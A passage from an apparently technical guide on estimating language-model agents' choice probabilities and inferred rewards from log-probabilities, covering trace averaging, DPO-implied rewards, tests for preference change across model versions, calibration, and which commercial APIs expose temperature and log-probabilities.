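Token probabilities along one trace don't show which case applies, because many uncertain tokens have no effect on the answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examined a long trace by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, sampling 16 completions at each line break. The estimated chance of a correct answer moved between 62% and 100% in the first quarter or so of the trace. Six of the ten points that the paper's comparison method picked for high token uncertainty came later, when every completion was already correct and the model was choosing between interchangeable wordings.

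*LoOPSD* (2026) includes a test that varied only the temperature of the reasoning and always took the most probable answer token. At temperatures from 0 to 1, the original Qwen3-1.7B solved between 41.6% and 43.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B solved between 73.6% and 75.9%, with no trend in either model. Some problems may still have become easier and others harder, with little effect on total accuracy.

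The effect of temperature also depends on how the token distribution is truncated. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), six models attempted competition mathematics problems with long reasoning. When sampling was limited to tokens with logits near the highest, they solved 39.6% at T = 1 and 40.2% at T = 1.3. With a top-p of 0.95, they solved 27.4% at T = 1.3. In the experiments by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, a higher temperature generally spread probability over more answers and made traces settle on one later, but its effect on accuracy varied by model.

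An experimenter who wants the final choice to follow the one-token rule can temper the averaged probabilities. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does this by raising the probability of each answer, averaged over traces, to a power *K*, which corresponds to T = 1/*K*. When *K* is a whole number, the experimenter can sample from the result by running the agent *K* times independently, keeping the answer if all the runs agree, and starting again otherwise. With *K* = 2, the agent in the example would pick A 84% of the time, and its log-odds would double from 0.83 to 1.66.

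### Averaging over traces

To estimate the policy's choice probability, the experimenter samples many complete traces, reads the answer's log-probability after each one, converts it to a probability, and takes the average:

$$\hat P(a)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a\mid z_i)$$

The traces must be independent and come from the agent's usual settings. If the agent samples its answer at a temperature other than 1, the experimenter has to apply that temperature to each trace's answer probabilities before averaging them. In the example, applying T = 2 after averaging would give 60% instead of the correct 66%.

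Converting to probabilities before averaging also matters. Averaging the log-odds in the example gives 0.7 × 4.6 − 0.3 × 4.6 = 1.84, which would mean the agent picks A 86% of the time.

The alternative is to let the model answer and count how often it picks A. Both methods are right on average, but they differ in how much they vary. Writing *p* for P(A | *z*) and P for its average over traces, the variance of a single counted answer splits into two parts:

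$$P(1-P)=\operatorname{Var}_z(p)+\mathbb{E}_z\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

The first part comes from differences between traces, and the second from randomness in the answer after each trace. Counting includes both parts and has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/*n*), while averaging removes the second part and has a standard error of √(Var(*p*)/*n*). The table compares the two methods with 100 traces.

| Probability of A after each trace | Standard error, averaging | Standard error, counting |
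|---|---|---|
| 0.99 in 70% of traces, 0.01 in 30% | 4.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.8 in half of traces, 0.6 in half | 1.0 point | 4.6 points |

In the second row, averaging over 100 traces is as precise as counting 2,100 answers. In the first row, averaging is barely more precise than counting, because each trace practically determines the answer. Estimating the log-odds there to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 1,700 traces by averaging and 1,800 by counting. With either method, halving the error takes four times as many traces.

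Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the same device in training. They attach the reference answer to each reasoning trace and use the probability the model assigns to that answer as the reward, instead of letting the model answer and checking the result. They prove that when only one answer string is correct, this leaves the training objective unchanged and never increases the variance of the training signal. The guarantee comes from Rao–Blackwellization, a classical technique that *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies to comparing two models' output distributions.

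The advantage depends on scoring every way of writing the answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) shows that when an answer can be written in several acceptable ways, counting can have the lower worst-case variance. For example, an experimenter might score one of four expressions at random and multiply its probability by four. If the model nearly always uses the same expression, the estimate will be far too high a quarter of the time and near zero otherwise.

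Errors can also arise where the trace meets the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that the last character of the answer's opening tag may be tokenized differently depending on what follows it. They avoided this by ending the trace just before that character. An experimenter who pastes in an answer should check that its tokens match those the model would have written.

Rare choices are the hardest case. If every trace gives an action a probability of 1 in 10,000, a single reading is enough. But suppose one trace in 10,000 makes the action nearly certain and all the others give it a probability of one in a million. A sample of 1,000 traces then has a 90% chance of including none that make the action nearly certain. In that case the readings would all agree, and their average would be about 100 times too low. Close agreement among sampled traces is therefore weak evidence that a dangerous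 action is rare.

### When one choice temperature does not fit

Even if an agent is Boltzmann-rational after every trace, its choice probabilities averaged over traces generally don't follow the Boltzmann rule with any single τ. The rule makes the log-odds between two options proportional to their reward gap, and averaging probabilities doesn't preserve that proportionality.

Suppose half of an agent's traces are careful and lead to choices with τ = 0.5, while the other half are careless and lead to choices with τ = 5. The rewards are the same in both halves.

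| Reward gap | Better option, careful traces | Better option, careless traces | Average | τ that fits the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 55% | 72% | 1.1 |
| 4 | nearly 100% | 69% | 84% | 2.4 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 88% | 94% | 3.6 |

Neither kind of trace changes as the reward gap grows. Careful traces produce almost no errors at large gaps, so careless ones account for nearly all the errors that remain. An analyst who looked at each gap separately might wrongly conclude that the agent becomes sloppier when more is at stake. Fitting one τ to all the choices would hide this pattern and predict badly. A τ of 2.4 matches the middle row but predicts 60% in the first row and 99% in the last.

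Traces may also focus on different attributes. In the 70/30 example, suppose the traces that lead to A are about price and those that lead to B are about speed. The experimenter then adds option C, which is nearly identical to B. After a price trace, A is still 99 times as likely as B, and C is as likely as B. After a speed trace, B and C are each 99 times as likely as A. The log-odds between A and B within each trace have not changed, but B and C now split the probability that B alone had after speed traces. Overall, the policy picks A 69% of the time and B 16%, so its log-odds of A over B rise from 0.83 to 1.48.

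Pitis's test of the Boltzmann model can detect this failure with near-copies, which arises here even though each trace passes the test on its own. An experimenter with log-probabilities can run the test both within traces and after averaging across them. If only the averaged log-odds change, a single τ is the wrong summary of the policy, though the Boltzmann rule may still describe the choice that follows each trace.

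## When log-probabilities reveal reward or a change in it

Even exact choice probabilities determine only the ratio of an agent's reward gaps to its choice temperature. To find the reward itself, an experimenter needs information beyond the choices to fix the scale. Developers who fine-tune language models often have this information on record because they chose the relevant setting.

### Comparing a trained model with its reference

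Preference training, the training on human feedback described earlier, trades reward against drift from a reference model. For a prompt *x* and complete answers *y*, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x)\left[R(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

P is the trained model's probability and P_ref is the reference model's. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how much each unit of divergence costs. (It is unrelated to Helzner's belief weights and to the inverse temperature in the bandit studies.)

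Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one. We can check the solution by solving this equation for R and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(*x*) minus β times the divergence of P from P\*. Only the divergence depends on P, and it is smallest when P equals P\*.

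Once training has reached this optimum, the reward is therefore

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the experimenter compares two answers to the same prompt. The reward gap between the answers is β times the change in their log-odds from the reference model to the trained one.

Suppose the reference model picks A over B 73% of the time and the trained model picks A 95% of the time. The log-odds of picking A have risen from 1 to 3. If β is 0.1, training gave A 0.2 more reward than B.

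The trained model's log-odds alone can give the wrong sign for the difference in reward between two options. If the reference model picked A 98% of the time and the trained model picks it 92% of the time, the log-odds of A have fallen from about 4 to about 2.5. Training rewarded B more than A, even though the agent still nearly always picks A.

An analyst who ignored the reference model and fitted the Boltzmann rule with τ = β would obtain R + β log P_ref instead of R, up to a constant. That quantity describes the trained agent's choices as well as R and the reference model do together, but it includes every tendency the model had before preference training. R is therefore a better measure of what training encouraged, though it doesn't fully describe what the agent now favours.

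Even when β is known, it also gives the scale only relative to the reward used in training, because doubling both that reward and β trains the same model, as Pitis pointed out. In direct preference optimisation, the unit of reward depends on how noisy people's choices were when they compared the answers. Rafailov and colleagues put the formula for R into the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options with a choice temperature of 1. They then train the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward gap of 1 means raters prefer the better answer 73% of the time. If the raters had cared just as much about the answers but been twice as noisy, every recovered gap would be half as large.

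### When the formula gives the wrong reward

If β is unknown, the experimenter can recover only the ratios of reward gaps, as with an unknown choice temperature.

Stopping training early can distort even those ratios. Suppose that A and C each earn 0.2 more than B, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the log-odds of A over B and of C over B would each have risen by 2. If training stopped when both had risen by 1, the formula would give gaps of 0.1, which are half the true size but in the right ratio. Training rarely progresses so evenly. If the data included many comparisons of A with B and few of C with B, the log-odds might have risen by 1.8 and 0.6. The formula would then give gaps of 0.18 and 0.06, as though A earned more than C.

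Direct preference optimisation may have no finite optimum. If raters chose A over B in every comparison in the dataset, the training loss keeps falling as the log-odds of A over B grow, so the recovered reward gap depends on when the developer stopped training.

Comparing answers to different prompts also fails, because the log-ratios of trained to reference probability don't reflect reward that all answers to a prompt share. If every answer to one prompt earns 10 and every answer to another earns 0, training doesn't favor any answer to either prompt over the others, so all the log-ratios are zero despite the difference in reward. For an agent, each situation is a new prompt, so the formula doesn't show which situations training made it value more.

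The sign of a single log-ratio is no more informative, because a negative value does not mean that training penalised the answer. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), a sequel on token-level rewards, points out that the average of β log(P/P_ref) over the reference model's own answers must be negative whenever the two models differ. The paper uses this to explain why the log-ratios of both preferred and rejected answers can fall during training while the gap between them widens.

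An entropy bonus, which some training methods add to keep a model's output varied, also changes the formula. If the objective includes η times the entropy of the model's answers, the optimum satisfies

$$R(a)-R(b)=(\beta+\eta)\,\ell_{\text{trained}}-\beta\,\ell_{\text{ref}}$$

where ℓ is the log-odds of A over B. With β = η = 0.1 and no reward for either answer, training halves the log-odds, say from 2 to 1. An experimenter who forgot the bonus would conclude that training had rewarded B by 0.1.

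Comparing different wordings of one action provides a partial check. If every wording earns the same reward, optimal training multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, so "take lamp" and "get lamp" should have equal log-ratios. The formula then also applies to the action's total probability. Unequal log-ratios mean either that training fell short of its optimum or that the reward depended on wording.

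Reasoning traces allow a similar check. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the optimum changes the log-odds by the same amount after every trace and overall, when probabilities are averaged over traces. In the earlier example, the log-odds were 4.6 or −4.6 after each trace and 0.83 overall. A reward gap equal to β in favour of A would raise these figures to 5.6, −3.6 and 1.83. A's overall probability would increase mostly because traces that lead to A would become more common, rising from 70% to 86% of all traces. If the experimenter finds that the log-odds change by 1 within traces but by 0.2 overall, the formula does not apply.

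### Reading a reward from one model's logits

Several papers derive rewards from a single model without comparing it to a reference model. They treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. An entropy-regularised agent then picks the next token with probability exp((Q − V)/β), where Q is the token's long-run value and V is the current state's value, calculated as in the earlier workshop example.

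The softmax has the same form, so the logits can be treated as Q. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is optimal for some reward. This is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model has a goal, because a model with random weights is also optimal for some reward.

Subtracting the value of the next state from a token's logit gives the token's reward. In the earlier example with six endings after L and one after R, setting β to 1 and using log-probabilities as logits gives L a reward of −0.51 and each of its endings a reward of −1.79. Adding 5 to the logits of all six endings is again potential shaping. It changes no probability, but it lowers L's reward to −5.51 and raises each ending's to 3.21.

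The total for each complete string that starts with L is −2.30 either way, the logarithm of its probability, 0.1. With this choice of logits, the reward of a string is its log-probability. The string that starts with R has a reward of −0.92, higher than that of any string that starts with L, even though the agent starts with L more often.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, call the result an *endogenous reward*. For a complete answer, they obtain the assumed temperature α times the answer's log-probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They argue that next-token training is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from expert behaviour. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this result, including that the training data come from a near-optimal expert.

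Ordinary web text fits that assumption poorly because its writers had many different goals. Li and colleagues acknowledge that answers occurring more often in the training data get a higher reward. In the earlier example of explanations for a closed bar, the endogenous reward with α = 1 would be 4 higher for 3:00 than for 3:30, which is implausible as a measure of what anyone wanted.

This approach also does not determine the scale of the reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which extracts rewards from models fine-tuned on demonstrations, describes its reward as unique up to potential shaping. But it sets the temperature to 1 throughout, and any other value would rescale the reward. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a pre-trained model's logits contain a reward function that captures the logical consistency of its data. The equivalence between logits and Q does not establish this,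 because it would also hold for a model trained on inconsistent text.

Li and colleagues acknowledge one of these limits. Even full knowledge of the expert's policy would not reveal the true reward, so they try to bound the error in predicted preferences between pairs of answers. If the log-probabilities of the model and the expert differ by at most ε at every token, the predicted and true preference probabilities differ by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens. With α = 1, H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.5. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the bound is uninformative for answers of that length unless the model matches the expert more closely.

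### Do the extracted rewards predict anything?

A reward that is not unique could still be useful if it predicted preferences the experimenter had not used to derive it. Li and colleagues report that endogenous rewards outperform asking a language model to judge answers and can outperform reward models trained on human comparisons. This is evidence that log-probabilities contain information about the quality of answers, but it is weaker evidence about what a model is trying to achieve, because a model can assign high probability to good answers just by imitating good writers.

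Rafailov and colleagues ran small tests on models trained by direct preference optimisation to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they changed a correct summary of a job offer to give the wrong salary and position level. The token-level log-ratios identified both errors, although training had only used comparisons of whole summaries. This is encouraging, but one example doesn't show how often the log-ratios would identify such errors.

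They also tested beam search, which keeps several likely partial texts at each step to find a likely complete one. According to their theory, searching a trained model for likely answers is the same as searching for answers with a high reward after the penalty for drift. On 256 test posts, keeping five partial texts instead of one improved the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-preferred ones, by 10% to 15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The most probable answers were therefore not the best ones, which they should have been if the log-probabilities had matched GPT-4's preferences. Running the same search on the reference model would show how much of the initial gain came from beam search itself.

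Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The *implicit* kind scores an answer by β log(P/P_ref). The *explicit* kind adds a small layer that converts the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score.

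In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer the answers that agreed. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit models were only about 2% accurate, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

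Razin and colleagues trace this to how training changes token probabilities. Raising one token's probability lowers the probability of others, and the tokens of a paraphrase are often likely at the same point in the text. Training on "take lamp" can therefore make "get lamp" less likely, even if the two deserve the same reward. Comparing log-ratios across wordings would detect this kind of failure.

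Their larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set trained on general chat and the other on mathematics. The table gives the share of answer pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly.

| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar to training | 75% | 65% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
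| Mathematics | Similar to training | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wording | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The log-ratios predicted preferences in several rows, and in the third they beat the explicit models by 10 points. But after training on mathematics, a change in how solutions were written reduced their accuracy to nearly chance, while the explicit models still ranked 99% of pairs correctly. The data contained the information needed to rank the pairs, but the log-ratios did not generalize to new wordings. Dropping the reference probability from the score did not explain the gap.

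Log-probabilities can also reveal a learned preference that observed choices miss. Razin and colleagues trained a small model to prefer correct Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The model's log-ratios ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99% of the time, but it never wrote a correct one. This happened because training can double or triple the probability of an extremely unlikely answer without making it likely. If an agent's log-odds of taking some action rise from −30 to −28, an experimenter who counts actions will never see the change, but the formula gives a reward gap of 2β.

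### Comparing two versions of one agent

Experimenters often don't know how a developer trained an update, let alone the value of β. They can still ask whether a new version has the same preferences as the old one, apart from their scale.

An experimenter can do this by measuring the log-odds of many pairs of options in both versions and plotting each pair as a point, with the old log-odds on the horizontal axis and the new ones on the vertical axis. If the choice temperature has changed, or every reward gap has changed by the same factor, all the points lie on a straight line through the origin. The table shows three pairs under two imaginary updates.

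| Pair | Before | After a rescaling | After a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow delivery | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 (73%) | 1.0 (73%) |
| Cheap or expensive hotel | 1.0 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Aisle or window seat | −0.5 (38%) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.6 (65%) |

In the rescaling, every value halves, which more noise and uniformly lower stakes explain equally well.

In the reversal, the first two pairs behave the same way, but the agent now prefers the aisle seat. No positive factor turns −0.5 into +0.6, so a change in noise alone cannot explain this if the agent is Boltzmann-rational in both versions. A change of preference can be visible without reversing a choice. If the third value had stayed at −0.5 while the others halved, the points would also have missed the line.

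The reversal still does not show exactly what changed. The agent may have become twice as noisy and acquired a new preference about seats. Or it may be as noisy as before, with weaker preferences about delivery and hotels and a new one about seats. Concluding that only the seat preference changed requires assuming that the other two stayed fixed.

The number of options on a menu also limits the test. Two options give only one log-odds value, so any change that keeps its sign looks like a rescaling. A third option adds a second independent value, and the log-odds of A over C are then the sum of those of A over B and B over C. An experimenter who suspects that noise rose more in some situations than in others can fit a separate factor to each menu, but the test then needs at least three options on every menu.

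The test also requires that noise alone not reverse either version's preferences. A higher decoding temperature can reverse a preference when actions have several spellings or depend on long calculations, as in earlier examples, and on the plot this would look like a new preference. The test is most reliable when both versions choose in a single token, with the same prompts and T = 1.

### Testing for equal preferences up to scale

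In 1993, the marketing researchers Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a statistical test for the same problem in studies of consumers. Directly comparing the weights fitted to two groups of shoppers may suggest that they value price and quality differently when one group just chooses more erratically.

Their procedure first fits a Boltzmann model to each group separately and adds the two log-likelihoods, which measure how well the models fit. It then fits both groups together with one set of weights, but allows a common factor to scale all the weights for one group. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood. If the statistic is too large to be due to chance, the groups differ in more than scale, and the procedure stops. Otherwise, a second test removes the common factor to check whether the two scales are equal.

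For a language model, the two versions replace the groups, and the log-odds of each pair can replace the weights. With three pairs, separate fits have six free numbers and the joint fit has four, so the statistic should exceed 6.0 only 5% of the time if the preferences differ at most in scale. With 100 recorded choices per pair from each version, at exactly the rates in the table, the reversal gives a statistic of about 14, which is strong evidence against a pure rescaling. If the seat preference had stayed at −0.5, the statistic would be about 1, and 100 choices per pair would be far too few to detect the change.

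Log-probabilities remove the sampling error and with it the meaning of the 5% threshold. No two versions of a model will have exactly proportional log-odds, so a strict test would reject every update. The experimenter can instead estimate the common factor as

$$k=\frac{\sum_i x_i\,y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

where *x* and *y* are the old and new log-odds, and ask how far the points lie from the line *y* = *kx*. For the reversal, *k* is 0.42. The fitted line misses the first two pairs by 0.16 and 0.08 but misses the seat pair by 0.81.

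To judge whether such distances are large, the experimenter can make harmless changes, such as rewording the prompts or swapping the order of the options, then measure the log-odds again in the old version and see how far the points move. If rewording alone moves pairs by 0.8, the seat result is unremarkable. Swapping the order also guards against a bias towards the option listed first, which would otherwise shift all the points up or down and stop the line from passing through the origin.

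Quirks of wording can also look like a rescaling. If each log-odds value is a stable preference plus a prompt quirk that differs between versions, and the preferences have four times the variance of the quirks, the fitted *k* will be about 0.8, even though the agent is no noisier and its preferences are no weaker. Predicting the old log-odds from the new ones can detect this. A true halving gives a factor of 0.5 in the original direction and 2 in reverse, while quirks of equal size in both versions give about 0.8 in both directions.

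### Calibration after preference training

A model is *calibrated* if answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct about 80% of the time. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training had made a language model overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but sampling at a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this.

Uniformly rescaling the log-odds would have this effect. If training had multiplied them all by 2.5, an answer that previously had a 73% chance would now have a 92% chance, and sampling at a temperature of 2.5 would bring it back to 73%.

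The formula for preference training gives no general reason to expect log-odds to be multiplied by 2.5, since it adds a reward gap divided by β to each value. This has the same effect as multiplying by 2.5 only if each reward gap is 1.5β times the original log-odds. That could be approximately true if raters preferred correct answers and the model already favoured those answers in proportion to how clearly correct they were.

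A model can be well calibrated after the adjustment even if its old log-odds have not returned. A model that gives every answer a probability equal to its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated. So is a model that gives higher probabilities on easier questions, in line with its accuracy on them, but its log-odds on individual questions are very different. A plot of the old log-odds against the new ones can distinguish these cases, while a calibration curve cannot.

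Later findings suggest that a single temperature is less adequate than it seemed. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report also showed that further training had damaged the pre-trained model's calibration. In 2024, Johnathan Xie and colleagues trained an add-on that chooses a separate temperature for each token, because the loss of calibration varied between predictions. They reported that it improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods. If different predictions need different temperatures, preference training did more than rescale all the logits by one constant. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and each new update needs its own test.

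### What an anchor assumes

An experimenter needs an *anchor* to separate a change in noise from a change in stakes after a pure rescaling. An anchor is something whose value the experimenter assumes has not changed, such as a payoff. Suppose the slot-machine agent also chooses between one extra point and none, and the experimenter measures this choice and the slot-machine choice before and after an update.

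| | Before | After, both halve | After, only the machine choice halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, better machine over worse | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, one extra point over none | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reward gap between the machines, in points | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Choice temperature, if a point is always worth 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The third row can be interpreted without assuming anything about the scale. If only the machine choice halves, the agent's preference for the better machine has weakened compared with its preference for a point, so its relative values have changed.

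The last row does depend on the assumption. If both log-odds halve and we assume that the value of a point is fixed, the choice temperature must have doubled. But the log-odds would be the same if the agent valued both points and machines half as much, so assuming a constant choice temperature implies that a point is now worth 0.5. The log-probabilities are equally consistent with both assumptions.

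Requiring the reward weights to sum to one works the same way. Suppose an agent chooses between tools that differ in accuracy and speed. One extra unit of accuracy adds 3 to the log-odds of picking a tool, and one extra unit of speed adds 1. After an update, an extra unit of either adds 3. How we describe this update depends on how we fix the scale.

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Weights sum to one | accuracy 0.75, speed 0.25, τ = 0.25 | accuracy 0.5, speed 0.5, τ = 0.17 |
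| Accuracy always has weight 1 | speed 0.33, τ = 0.33 | speed 1, τ = 0.33 |
| Speed always has weight 1 | accuracy 3, τ = 1 | accuracy 1, τ = 0.33 |

In the first row, the agent cares less about accuracy, cares more about speed and has become less noisy. In the second, it cares more about speed and its noise is constant. In the third, it cares less about accuracy and its noise has fallen by two-thirds. All three rows predict the same choices. The only change common to all three is that the agent used to weigh accuracy three times as heavily as speed and now weighs them equally. Helzner's 0-to-1 utility scale is another anchor of this sort.

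*The Missing Coefficients*, which uses the sum-to-one rule, also standardises the difference between each pair of outputs so that its largest component is 1. A pair that differs slightly on every attribute therefore counts the same as a pair that differs ten times as much in the same proportions. Under the Boltzmann rule, a user should choose much more consistently between the second pair, so the fitted τ reflects the standardisation as well as the user's noise. The paper uses simulations to check its uncertainty estimates for the weights divided by τ, the quantity that choices can determine. Its 90% intervals contained the true values about 89% of the time with as few as 10 comparisons, although the simulated users followed the paper's own model. The paper also proves that comparisons give no direct information about attributes on which the outputs never differ, so no scale rule can compensate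 for a narrow choice of pairs.

Observing the agent in more environments does not remove the need for an anchor, because if one reward function and one choice temperature fit every environment, doubling both fits them all too. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who showed that combining behaviour from several environments can still make an inferred reward less ambiguous. Combining behaviour in this way can rule out some forms of potential shaping.

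An unrelated task can help distinguish a change in reward from a change in choice temperature. The experimenter must assume that both tasks share one temperature and that the value the model assigns to correct answers has not changed. Suppose the model's slot-machine log-odds halve after an update, while its log-odds on simple factual questions stay the same. Under these assumptions, the temperature has not changed, and the model now assigns half as much value to the difference in winnings. If both sets of log-odds halve, the same assumptions imply that the model has become noisier. However, an update that halved the value the model assigns to both correct answers and winnings would produce the same log-odds.

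## What experimenters can set and read on real models

To compare an agent's log-odds before and after an update, an experimenter needs a known temperature and a readable probability for each option. By the autumn of 2026, several of the most capable commercial models offered neither. Both are still available on some cheaper commercial models with reasoning switched off, and on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run.

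### What each provider allows

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the model accepts no custom temperature or top-p and returns no log-probabilities. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, and its announcement mentions no change to these limits. Experimenters can send a test request to check whether they still apply before planning a study around the newer model.

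On OpenAI's cheaper models, experimenters can set temperature and top-p and read log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can be set to a reasoning level of "none". At every other level, developers must remove all three parameters from their requests, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide current in November 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol never accepts them because its reasoning cannot be turned off.

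Anthropic has also restricted sampling settings. Anthropic's *Class*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, rules out setting top-p or top-k on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Several of these models also no longer let users change the temperature. *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model*, a software support notice, quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects any temperature other than the default. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, documents the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that sampling settings can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's interface did not return log-probabilities in 2025, and the release notes from late September to 9 November 2026 do not announce that feature.

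In late 2025, Google's Gemini interface accepted temperatures from 0 to 2 and could return log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, though not on every model. Google advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1, because lower values could make it repeat itself or perform worse.

| Model | Date of the rule | Temperature | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | fixed | none |
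| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | November 2026 | 0 to 2 | up to 20 tokens per position |
| The same three, reasoning on | November 2026 | fixed | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | custom values can return an error | none announced |
| Gemini 3 | late 2025 | 0 to 2, with 1 recommended | up to 20 tokens per position, where supported |
| Open-weight models | any | any | every token, including reasoning |

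The ranges for OpenAI's models come from *Create a model response*, the reference for OpenAI's main interface. The reference describes settings for all models together, so a particular model may not accept every setting listed. The interface attaches log-probabilities to the text of the model's message, so an experimenter who wants them should have the agent write its choice as text instead of calling a tool. The lowest limit it allows on a reply is 16 tokens. Experimenters therefore can't use the one-token cap that Wang and colleagues used in the two-planet game, and have to read the first token and discard the rest.

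A request for log-probabilities can also succeed without returning them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 accepted a request for the most likely tokens but returned no log-probabilities unless the request also used a second setting to include them.

None of the commercial models in the table returns log-probabilities for hidden reasoning. When a model reasons before choosing, the probability of each choice has to be averaged over reasoning traces, so even exact log-probabilities for the final answer would miss much of the randomness. With an open-weight model, an experimenter can save each trace, compute the probability of any answer that might follow it, and restart generation from any token.

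Anthropic's restrictions also rule out some of the workarounds described earlier. Haiku 5.5 can reject a reply that the experimenter has started for it, so supplying "my answer is:" and reading what follows may fail. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reject requests that force the model to call a tool, another way to impose a fixed format. That leaves running the same prompt many times at the default settings and counting the choices, which measures the agent only at the provider's temperature.

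Providers have replaced the temperature setting with a reasoning-effort setting, which is a poor substitute in these experiments. More reasoning may make choices more consistent, but it can also change which option the model prefers, and no formula relates effort to log-odds.

### What a short list of tokens leaves out

When a model returns only its most likely tokens, an unlisted token can't be more likely than the last one listed, or have more than the total probability left over. If X has a probability of 60% and the twentieth and last listed token has 0.1%, an unlisted option Y has at most 0.1%. The log-odds of X over Y are therefore at least ln(600), or about 6.4, with no upper limit because Y could be arbitrarily unlikely.

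The missing tokens matter more when an experimenter uses probabilities at T = 1 to predict behaviour at a higher temperature. Suppose a service lists only two tokens, X at 60% and Y at 37%. The remaining 3% could belong to one token or be spread evenly over 100,000. At T = 2, tokens outside the list would make up 11% of replies in the first case and 98% in the second. X's share among replies of X or Y would be 56% in both cases, because the other tokens don't affect the odds between X and Y. An experimenter can therefore use a short list to predict the choice between two listed options, but can learn almost nothing from it about how often the agent will give an invalid answer.

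Some interfaces let users add a number *b*, called a logit bias, to the logit of a chosen token. This adds *b* to the token's log-odds against all other tokens combined, which can bring a rare token onto the list of most likely tokens that the interface returns. If a token has a probability of 18% with a bias of 10, its log-odds are −1.5 with the bias and −11.5 without it, so its original probability is about 1 in 100,000.

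In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities and logit biases to recover part of the final layer of commercial language models, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The interface that OpenAI now recommends has no logit-bias setting.

### Checking what a reported probability describes

An experimenter can test whether a service computes its log-probabilities before or after it applies temperature and top-p. The test requires at least two sampling settings, because both methods give identical values at T = 1 with no truncation.

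The experimenter also needs a prompt with two one-token answers whose probabilities are not too close. Suppose the service reports a probability of 88% for one answer, X, at T = 1, and X also makes up 88% of the sampled answers. The experimenter then requests T = 2, records the new reported probability, and samples again.

| What the service does | Reported for X at T = 2 | Sampled X at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
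| Applies T = 2 and reports raw probabilities | 88% | 73% |
| Applies T = 2 and reports probabilities after it | 73% | 73% |
| Ignores the requested temperature | 88% | 88% |
| Converts 2 to 1.3 and reports raw probabilities | 88% | 82% |

With a thousand samples at each temperature, the standard error here is at most about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish all four rows. If the reported log-probabilities are raw, dividing the reported log-odds by the sampled log-odds gives the temperature the service actually applied. For the last row, which uses the conversion documented for one DeepSeek model, this is 2/1.54, or about 1.3.

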